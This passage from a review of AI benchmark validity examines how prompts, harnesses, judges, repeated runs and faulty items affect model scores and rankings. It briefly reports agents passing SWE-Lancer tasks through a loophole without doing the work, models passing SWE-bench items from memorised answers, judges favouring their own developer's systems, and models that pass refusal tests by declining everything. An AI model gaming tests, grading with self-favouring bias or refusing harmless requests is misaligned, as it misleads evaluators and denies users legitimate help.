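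The models' rankings after extra training seem to reflect differences that existed beforehand, which is good evidence against the objection that the training simply makes all the models alike. Before the extra training, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have been trained on. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, this measure predicted the later rankings well (average τ of 0.78). The prediction was much weaker for models with instruction training (0.51), perhaps because that training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

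The experiment took considerable computing. It required 1,464 trained models, and the researchers tried three settings for each. They left out models with more than 14 billion parameters to save computing. Nearly all the benchmarks had short, checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about essays or summaries. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks on which training had odd effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. Dropping them may make the method look more dependable than it is.

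Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies do not let outsiders train their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the company is then at fault. They may be right, but the models most people want to compare would still be missing from the ranking. The researchers also point out that if one benchmark's ranking carries over to others, evaluators can run fewer benchmarks, which would offset some of the cost.

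The new ranking also compares models on a different quality, how well they would perform after further training, which the researchers call "potential". This suits companies that plan to adapt a model to their own data, the intended users of LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard based on the method. But a hospital that wants to use a model without further training needs to know how well it works now. If a developer has already prepared its model for discharge letters, that preparation is an advantage to the hospital, and a ranking that removes its effect would leave out something the hospital needs to know.

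Advocates of validation could even cite these results in their favour. After the extra training, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 70 per cent, and it rose with the amount of computing used to train the models. This helps anyone who wants one stable ranking, but if the mathematics and medicine benchmarks produce much the same order, neither provides much evidence about mathematics or medicine in particular. In testing terms, the extra training gives the rankings more convergent validity but less discriminant validity.

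### What a ranking leaves open

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, start from Messick's view that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, and work out what each kind of conclusion needs. They write the relationship as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measured performance, A is a set of additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. Applied to the discharge letters, their scheme looks like this:

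| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| A would beat B on more letters from these wards | The letters are a random sample, there are enough of them, and neither model trained on them |
| A would also beat B at other hospitals | The order stays the same with different letters and reasonable changes to the scoring |
| A is the more faithful summariser of medical letters | The letters and the scoring rule cover what "faithful" means |
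| The hospital should use A | The score reflects the harm that errors do, and the test resembles daily work |
| No model could do much better | The models tested include nearly the best possible, and the letters contain all the information needed |

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the scheme to ImageNet and largely agree with Hardt. The retests support the conclusion that a model with a higher ImageNet score is usually better at classifying images, but not that a model with a 10 per cent error rate on ImageNet will have the same error rate elsewhere. Salaudeen and Hardt make the same distinction, and warn against extending their result to benchmarks that people use to measure what a model can do.

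The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hardt's evidence is about choosing between designs, while the advocates of validation mostly worry about claims such as "this model can reason" or "this model is safe enough". Even a stable ranking cannot settle those claims. Model A may be more faithful than model B, for example, while both are too unreliable for patients' records.

In weather forecasting, for example, the AI model GraphCast beat the leading physics-based system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. Meteorologists had chosen the tasks carefully, so the result was good evidence of accuracy. But energy market planners also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, which GraphCast did not provide. Its forecasts for later days also tended to be blurry, because blurring lowers the risk of a bad score under the benchmark's rules.

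Interpreting low scores also requires assumptions. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams used survey data to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds in the United States. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The scores may be low because the survey missed relevant information, not because young people's lives are unpredictable. When researchers later interviewed some of the families, they learned that one girl had done better than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family, whom the survey had never asked about.

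## Whether unreported choices change scores and rankings

Hardt can live with inaccurate scores as long as the better model still comes out ahead. Researchers who put documentation first doubt that anyone can rely even on that without knowing how each score came about. The disagreement is easier to test after splitting a score into parts:

score = model + setting + (model × setting) + chance

A setting is any choice the evaluator makes, such as the prompt. Part of a setting's effect on scores is the same for every model, so it does not change the ranking. The rest, called the model × setting interaction, differs between models and can change their ranking. Chance can also change the ranking.

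The part of a score change that all models share distorts comparisons unless all the scores come from the same setting. If two papers used different prompts and published neither, a reader who compares their scores will credit one model with points that came from its prompt.

### Two older cases: BLEU and MMLU

For many years the main score in machine translation was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Before scoring, software splits both texts into words and punctuation marks, which it can do in several ways. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) used several common methods to score the output of one system from a 2017 competition. The system's German-to-English translations scored 31.2 with one method and 33.0 with the competition's own. Across 12 language directions the gap averaged about one point, and Post notes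 that such gaps are often larger than the improvements papers report. Adding a constant would not correct for the difference, because the competition's method gave higher scores than the other one for German to English but lower scores for English to Czech.

Post then tried to work out which method each of seven influential papers had used. He could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. One team had mentioned an extra processing step only on its website. The test set was also ambiguous, because a popular English–German set from 2014 exists in versions of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

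Post scored only one system, so he shows that unreported settings make comparisons between papers unsafe, but not that they would change the ranking of systems scored in the same way. His remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that processes the human translation itself and prints a line recording every setting.

In the second case, the order of the models did change. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, traced the difference to the harness in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* It put the same questions to eight models with three different programs. The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM made the model write a letter. The leaderboard's harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the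 probabilities of the complete answers, text included. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether "Choices" came before the options.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.9 points lower on the EleutherAI harness than on HELM and Falcon-40B scored 4.4 points lower, while Falcon-7B scored 7.2 points higher. Only three of the 28 pairs of models changed order, which supports Hardt's side. But two of those changes moved Falcon-40B from third place to first, and most visitors to a leaderboard want to know which model is on top. EleutherAI's contributors have since changed their harness to match the original code.

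### Prompts and answer formats

Model developers did not disclose much more about their methods after that. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a score of 71.8 per cent from the paper on Google's Gemini, where outside researchers measured 65.22. It says that many such papers give too little information about their prompts for anyone to recreate them. The developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of the model, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, got an average of 55 over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but could not identify them, because evaluators often leave out the prompt and temperature.

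In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of popular benchmarks without changing the right answers. A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63 per cent of cases, though a changed ranking can mean only that two nearly equal models swapped places. The researchers ran each test only once, so they cannot separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

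In their results, typos and other changes to words lowered GPT-5's score by up to 9.3 points, averaged over six benchmarks, but an evaluator is unlikely to add typos by accident. Two harnesses could more easily differ in padding, meaning stray spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, without anyone noticing. Padding lowered the score of the small model Llama 3.1 8B by up to 21.6 points, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9 and GPT-5's by only 0.8. A comparison of small models with large ones could therefore depend on a few blank lines, while a comparison of those two commercial models probably would not.

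Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers blame the prompt for a fault in the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompt templates. When they scored multiple-choice answers by the probability of each option, Gemma 2, a small Google model, scored between 25 and 90 per cent on the science test ARC-Challenge, depending on the template. When a model judge read its written answers instead, the template made almost no difference. Among four open models, switching to the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

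The effect was weaker on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90, but that includes three commercial models, and a wider spread of ability makes any ranking easier to reproduce. The prompt still mattered, since human graders found that the model under test was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others on 27 per cent of the questions they checked.

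Scoring can be improved without a model judge. On a set of mathematics problems, an ordinary program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. The rule for reading the answer was also the main difference between the three MMLU programs. This rule probably matters more than the wording of the question, so benchmark papers that print the prompt but not the rule omit the more important detail.

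Rankings on some tests still change with the format of the questions. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 equivalent formats. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked anywhere from first to nearly last depending on the format, while on another the rankings hardly changed. Evaluators would have to check each benchmark for this effect.

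For recent reasoning models on a simple test, the prompt may matter very little. *Why benchmarking is hard*, in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, reports that four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond use different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1. In the newsletter's tests of the open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, average scores fell between 74 and 80 per cent. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs with identical settings.

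### Software around the model

Agents depend on a scaffold, the software that gives them tools and passes the results back. The newsletter reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 per cent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 per cent. It describes the scaffold as far more important than the prompt.

The scaffold also changes over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on text length together, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. Without that note, a reader could easily have mistaken the higher scores for progress in AI.

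Some deviations change scores too little to need a warning. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run properly on its machines. Leaving out the same tasks changes GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent. The omission could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all the other tasks and none of the 16.

Few papers report which company's servers ran the model, though this can matter even more. The newsletter found that some of the companies hosting the same open models cut answers short or returned empty ones. The instruction on how much the model should reason never reached one service, so gpt-oss did equally well at its low, medium and high settings. Such faults can distort rankings because they were more common for a newly released model than for established ones. The newsletter counted every failed request as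 a wrong answer, which careful evaluators would not do, so its figures exaggerate the effect on published scores. Connection problems can also occur without a careless host. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own way of connecting to its model and the standard one.

### Repeated runs

An agent can take a different path each time it attempts a task. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score of the same model and scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Papers often report improvements of two or three points, which a single run cannot establish. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that it takes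 about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

Agents with larger gaps between their scores keep their order when a benchmark is run again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, ran eight agents three times each. The leader scored 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2 per cent, but it came first every time. The agents in second and last place also kept their positions, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

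Developers do not always say how many runs they averaged. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that Anthropic has switched between 5 and 10 trials for GPQA, and that OpenAI reports many results without the number of trials. Switching from 5 to 10 trials changes only the precision of the average. On AIME, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 and over 8 for o3. That change affects more than precision, because a majority vote does not measure how well a model does on a typical single answer.

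Such measures can give very different scores, as an invented example shows. Model A always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and never the others. Model B has a 50 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. On a single attempt, A wins by 60 per cent to 50. If a task counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, B wins by 97 to 60. If all five must succeed, A wins by 60 to 3. Any of these scores could appear in a table labelled only "accuracy". Researchers at Princeton University, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, add that A is much easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

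### When a gap of four points is too small

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. If one model answers 168 of them correctly and another answers 160, their scores are 84.8 and 80.8 per cent, a gap of 4.0 points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95 per cent margin of

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = 7.4 points

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is 198. The gap is well within the margin.

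But both models answered the same questions, and most questions were easy for both or hard for both. Those questions say nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number that only the first model solved and c the number that only the second solved. If b is 14 and c is 6, the margin for the paired comparison is

1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = 4.4 points

The true gap could then lie anywhere from −0.4 to 8.4 points, so the result narrowly fails to show which model is better. With the same pattern of answers, this method would need about 235 questions to bring the margin down to the size of the gap, while the first method would need about 670.

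Nobody can calculate the second margin from the two scores alone. If only the first model had answered 34 of the questions correctly, and only the second had answered another 26 correctly, the scores would be unchanged but the margin would be 7.6 points. Readers need item-level data to tell which case applies.

### These questions, or questions like them?

Both margins assume that the 198 questions stand for a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), separates two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

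If each model in the example gave the same answers on every run, their benchmark accuracy would be known exactly, and the first would be better by eight of these 198 questions. The margins would then concern only generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. So two evaluators could report the same score with different margins and both be right, as long as they say which accuracy they mean.

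Keller and colleagues also propose a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form it looks like this:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a − d

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82 per cent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 50 per cent chance on one of difficulty 1.5. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population of questions and estimates them together with the abilities.

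When the researchers applied the method to 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averaging but with narrower margins of error. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and spotting logical fallacies. The models tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but were less consistent on the fallacy questions. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters when deciding whether to ask a model the same question twice.

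The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, although the method offers some ways to check them. The method can't account for a prompt that nobody tried, and it treats a question with a wrong answer key as merely difficult. The "wider set" is also partly imaginary, since GPQA's questions are not a random sample of all possible science questions.

### The choice of model judge

When a benchmark uses a model judge, the judge's name may be the most important detail to document. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The judges read the same answers as the voters, and the researchers ranked nine AI systems by each judge's verdicts. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked two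 in a different order from the voters. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each differed from the voters on six pairs, and GPT-6 Luna differed on 15.

Collecting more verdicts does not necessarily help. Voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs, and on 16 of these, collecting up to 100 verdicts per pair from Luna did not reliably lead to the same preference. Three of the judges favoured systems from their own developer, and all five rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. These are the model-specific effects that critics of Hardt need to find.

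A common safeguard is to repeat the evaluation with a judge from another company. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, and only seven of those conclusions matched the voters'. Haiku and Luna reached the same conclusion on eight pairs and matched the voters on seven of them, but that left 15 pairs undecided. Checking Haiku against Flash-Lite did not help, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one.

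The study is small, and the researchers disclose that they dropped a sixth judge after seeing part of the results. Voters are also not always right, so a judge's low agreement with them may only reflect different preferences. The results show that the choice of judge changes the ranking, but they don't show which ranking is correct.

Judges are more dependable when they have an answer key. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, each with the correct answer and an answer to grade. The judges were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average. This figure may be slightly high, because the researchers usually treated a verdict shared by at least 90 per cent of the judges as the truth. But the judges made different kinds of mistakes. The share of errors that came from marking wrong answers as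 correct differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between judges.

At the average accuracy, a judge makes about 21 mistakes in 600 judgements. If 56.1 per cent of those mistakes were false passes instead of false fails, about 12 more correct answers and about 12 more wrong answers would pass, raising the score by 3.9 points. Much of that shift may be common to all models if one judge grades them all, but if each developer uses its own judge, the full shift affects the comparison between models.

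Rewording a judge's instructions can change rankings even on an apparently objective task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested several wordings and found that model rankings for correct answers on SQuAD v2, a reading test, barely agreed from one wording to another (an average τ of 0.18). GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. Each ranking used only 100 answers per task, so a few verdicts could change the order of closely matched models. By contrast, when *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced the judge for 11 models, scores changed more than the main ranking did.

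Evaluators cannot solve the problem by picking whichever judge did best on a test of judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ranked 21 judges on three such tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where judges try to match human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they try to recognise correct answers. Some of this difference means little, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny change could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge that suits one kind of grading may be poor at another, so the hospital was right to have clinicians check its judge on the hospital's own summaries.

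Norman and colleagues also warn against choosing a judge for its consistency. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when they asked again, but the order of the answers affected its verdicts more than any other judge's.

### Faulty tests and SWE-bench Verified

Random mistakes in an answer key tend to preserve the ranking of models, but the mistakes in SWE-bench Verified are not random. Each of its 500 tasks asks a model to repair a described fault in real software, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate task. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

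The company had studied the 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For instance, one test checks for a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

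The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is lower than in the sample. But the 82 faulty tasks already make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score was then 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark would have had little room left to separate the leading models.

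OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was missing from the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the software's release notes. When OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced fixes or details from at least some tasks.

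A model that has seen the answer passes such a task, which a programmer without the answer would fail. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six points the record had risen in the preceding six months. OpenAI did not measure how many points each model gained from memory, so the case does not prove that the ranking was wrong, but it shows how contamination and badly written tests can combine to favour particular models.

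The problem was in item descriptions that left out what the tests required. Better documentation of the benchmark as a whole would not have prevented this, because the tasks, tests and code were all public. Public access let OpenAI's engineers find the faults about 18 months after release, but it also made it easier for the answers to end up in training data.

Faulty items can distort some measurements more than they distort accuracy. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench made agents look overconfident by penalizing them for being confident in correct answers. When the researchers kept only tasks they had verified, almost every agent seemed better at predicting its own success.

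### Which omissions matter for rankings

If one evaluator tests all the models in the same way, failing to report a few broken tasks or the exact BLEU method will mostly affect the scores, not the rankings. The same is true of failing to report the number of runs, provided the gaps between models are large. Hardt's position holds up well in those cases, but not when the scores come from different papers, because any of these omissions can then determine which model looks better.

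An undisclosed rule for reading answers is more serious, because it can reorder models even within a single table, as it did with MMLU. An undisclosed judge can do the same when grading depends on preference. Errors by the company hosting a model and tests that reward memorised answers also affect some models more than others. The evidence that prompt wording matters is good for small and older models but thin for the newest ones. It is well established that scaffolds affect scores, but not how often they change the order of agents.

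A single large experiment could fill these gaps. Researchers would run a benchmark on ten current models with every combination of four prompts and two scaffolds or harnesses, five times each, for a total of 400 runs. If they kept all the outputs, they could then try different judges and rules for reading answers without running the models again. They could use the repeated runs to estimate how much scores vary by chance, then divide the remaining variation into effects shared across models and effects specific to particular models. If the model-specific effects were small compared with the usual gaps between leading models, missing settings would be inconvenient but would not threaten rankings.

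That would measure the effect of the choices, but not the effect of failing to report them. To measure the latter, researchers could ask 20 independent teams to compare the same two models on the same benchmark. Half would get only what the benchmark's makers originally published, and the other half would get a complete record with the prompt, harness version, scoring rule and judge. If teams in the first group disagreed about which model was better much more often than teams in the second, the missing documentation would be the cause. The researchers should choose two models with similar scores, since almost any method will rank a very good model above a very bad one.

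## How to choose among many benchmarks, and when to use none

Even if every benchmark came with its prompts and scoring rules, a buyer or regulator would still have to pick one. Companies mentioned 231 benchmarks in their 2025 release announcements alone, and many share a few broad labels, such as "reasoning". Someone who wants to know whether a model is biased may pick the best-known test with "bias" in its description and assume that any other would give a similar result.

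### Do tests with the same label agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They sorted the benchmarks under 11 labels, such as knowledge, privacy and refusal, based on how each benchmark's makers described its construct. Then they ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks. They were looking for convergent and discriminant validity, which here means that benchmarks correlate more strongly within a label than between labels.

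The main analysis excludes eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, and on the other four the models' scores depended too much on the form of their answers. For example, bAbI's instructions require a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 items ask for a two-step route, such as "west north". On those items, 47 of the 53 models scored zero.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability tests with the same label ranked the models consistently, but safety tests often did not. For refusal (declining harmful requests), bias, and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), correlations between tests with the same label were often close to zero or negative. Two buyers who each picked a refusal test could easily end up with different models. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated properties. If so, a buyer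 needs more than the label to know which property a test measures.

Capability tests had the opposite problem. Rankings on knowledge tests matched rankings on reasoning tests about as well as they matched rankings on other knowledge tests, and only summarisation rankings differed from the rest. A developer who reports one score for knowledge and another for reasoning therefore gives readers much less than two independent pieces of evidence. The researchers did not control for general ability, so the overlap may reflect current models more than a fault in the tests.

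They repeated the comparison with results on individual items from 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which items a model would get right, first from one shared ability score and then from a separate score for each benchmark. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the chance that an item the model got right receives a higher prediction than one it got wrong. If separate scores predict much better than a shared score, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

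| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One knowledge test, one reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| One refusal test, one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and researchers designed tests for it because a model can score well on refusal tests by declining every request. Models that score well on refusal do tend to score badly on over-refusal.

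The design of a test also affects its rankings. BBQ, the set of questions designed to elicit stereotypes, has items about gender and items about race. Models ranked more similarly on those two parts of BBQ than on the gender items of two different benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also report that a shared scoring format predicts agreement between tests better than a shared label does. Their evidence for this is limited because all but one of the refusal tests used a model judge, while none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did. This makes it very hard to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of measuring refusal. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did group with other multiple-choice tests, but it is only one test.

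Rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The accuracy score is often the only bias result that commercial developers report for a new model, so a model that appears less biased than its predecessor may just be better at reasoning.

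DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, has a different flaw. The model must guess from a list of personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the test compares its guesses across races and genders. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger gaps and get a worse score. By contrast, OR-Bench clearly belonged with the other tests of over-refusal.

These patterns held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones. The study used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, but Desai and colleagues published all the results, so the makers of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles.

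### Finding items that match a need

A buyer who distrusts labels and wants to read the items instead will find far too many to read. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that covers about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes a need in ordinary words, such as "programming in Go", and a language model writes three test questions that fit it, because invented questions resemble real items more closely than a description does. The tool then looks for the most similar real items, and a model discards obvious mismatches. A search takes about five seconds.

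Of the top 20 results, 89 per cent were relevant when the need was a subject such as law, and 84 per cent when it was a general skill such as creative writing. For specific applications, such as studying for a university entrance exam, only 56 per cent were relevant. These percentages count partly relevant items as successes, and the same model (GPT-5 mini) filtered and graded the results. Ten practitioners who checked a sample also found the results relevant. The hospital that wants to summarise discharge letters has a specific application, the type of need for which the tool did worst. The researchers suspect that few suitable items exist for such needs, which would be useful to know before buying a model based on its benchmark scores.

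The tool can also reveal narrow coverage. Changing a search from Python to Go, another programming language, returns far fewer items, so a high score for "programming" may mostly reflect performance on Python. In another example, the models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on related text-completion items. Both the format and the questions differed, so either could explain the drop.

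BenchBrowser does not check whether an item's answer key is correct. It also shows how models perform on the items it finds, which makes it easy to keep adjusting a search until a favourite model scores highest. Buyers can avoid this by choosing their items before they look at any scores.

### Scores for benchmarks

Two groups of researchers have tried to make the choice easier by giving benchmarks scores of their own. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks and calculated

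quality = 0.3 × (C + 1)/2 + 0.3 × D + 0.4 × A

C is the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with other benchmarks in the same field. D is the spread of the models' scores relative to the average score. A starts at 1 and falls each time a small model solves an item that a larger model from the same family gets wrong, since this may mean the item is faulty.

AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, ranked first with a quality score of 0.79, based on a C of 0.52, a D of 0.74 and an A of 0.85. SIQA, a test of social common sense, ranked last with 0.40, mainly because small models often beat larger ones on its items.

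AIME came first even though it agreed less with its field than any other benchmark did. The formula favours hard tests. D divides by the average score, so models that score 10 and 20 per cent count as nearly six times as far apart as models that score 80 and 90. A also stays high on hard tests, because a small model that solves almost nothing has almost no chance of beating a larger one, whatever the quality of the items. C lowers the score of a benchmark that measures something valuable the others miss. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular, and they rely on D and A to offset this.

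The researchers also used D and A to select the best 35 per cent of the items, which ranked the models almost as the full benchmarks did (τ = 0.93). However, a random 35 per cent did nearly as well, with an average τ of 0.91. The selected items did give more stable rankings across repeated samples, but a buyer who only wants to save money could probably use a random third of the items.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, cover many more benchmarks because they ran no tests themselves. They took scores for 158 benchmarks from developers' reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index gives roughly equal weight to how well a benchmark separates the models, how far the models are from saturating it, and how many capable models have a reported score on it. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first, and the much easier GSM8K ranked 140th.

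The index cannot detect wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam came first despite the disputed answers FutureHouse had reported, and SWE-Lancer came second despite a loophole that lets agents pass without doing the work. A faulty answer key can even raise a benchmark's position, because it lowers the scores of good models and the index counts the missing points as room for improvement.

Nearly a third of the index depends on which benchmarks developers choose to report, and they choose partly for marketing reasons. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops its own models. The researchers tested the index by comparing seven benchmarks widely seen as saturated, which averaged 0.225, with five that developers still use for leading models, which averaged 0.605. But recent use directly raises a benchmark's index score, so part of the gap comes from how the index is calculated, and the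 researchers claim only face validity for this test (the results look plausible). Both scoring schemes can help a buyer rule out benchmarks that no longer separate models, but a hospital can't use either to find out which of the remaining benchmarks measures faithfulness.

### A selection procedure

NAAIMES, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, set out a more thorough way to choose in its July 2026 guidance. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it builds on a US document, NIST AI 800-2. Condensed into a list, its advice is:

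1. Write down the purpose of the evaluation and define the construct, including what it leaves out.
2. Survey the public benchmarks and note what each one should contribute.
3. Compare each candidate's claims with how its makers built and validated it, and read some of the items.
4. Decide whether it measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts the outcome of interest. If it is only related, look for evidence of the connection, for example from experts.
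5. Check that it is neither too easy nor too hard for the models in question.
6. Assess the variety and number of items and the risk of contamination.
7. Consider the cost, the labour, and whether anyone has published results for comparison.

Suppose the hospital has surveyed the field and found three candidates, all invented here.

| | ClinQuiz | NewsBrief | LetterCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed construct | Medical knowledge | Faithful summarising | Faithful summarising of hospital letters |
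| Items | 1,200 exam questions | 900 newspaper articles | 300 discharge letters from two other hospitals |
| Fit with the purpose | Related at best | Right skill, wrong kind of text | Direct, apart from local habits of writing |
| Leading models' scores | 96 to 97 per cent | 78 to 91 per cent | 70 to 88 per cent |
| Scoring | Answer key | Model judge, checked by journalists | Model judge, checked by clinicians |
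| Contamination risk | High (public since 2022) | High (public since 2024) | Low (access by agreement only) |
| Smallest gap it can reliably detect | Hardly any gap left | About 3 points | About 5 points |
| Effort | One hour | One day | Three weeks, mostly for the data agreement |

The hospital should choose LetterCheck. ClinQuiz involves no summarising, and the leading models get nearly perfect scores on it. NewsBrief is quick, and its results would be precise because it has three times as many items as LetterCheck, but it tests summaries of newspaper articles, which contain no drug doses or pasted-in laboratory results. The hospital might also run NewsBrief as a second check. If different models score best on the two benchmarks, the clinicians can read the summaries that caused the difference.

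The guidance does not cover how to weigh one strength against another, what to do if every candidate benchmark is poor, how to build a new one, or how to interpret the results.

### How many items are enough?

The detectable gaps in the table come from a power calculation. Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. NAAIMES recommends the calculation without giving a formula. A standard one for two models that answer the same items is

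n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g²

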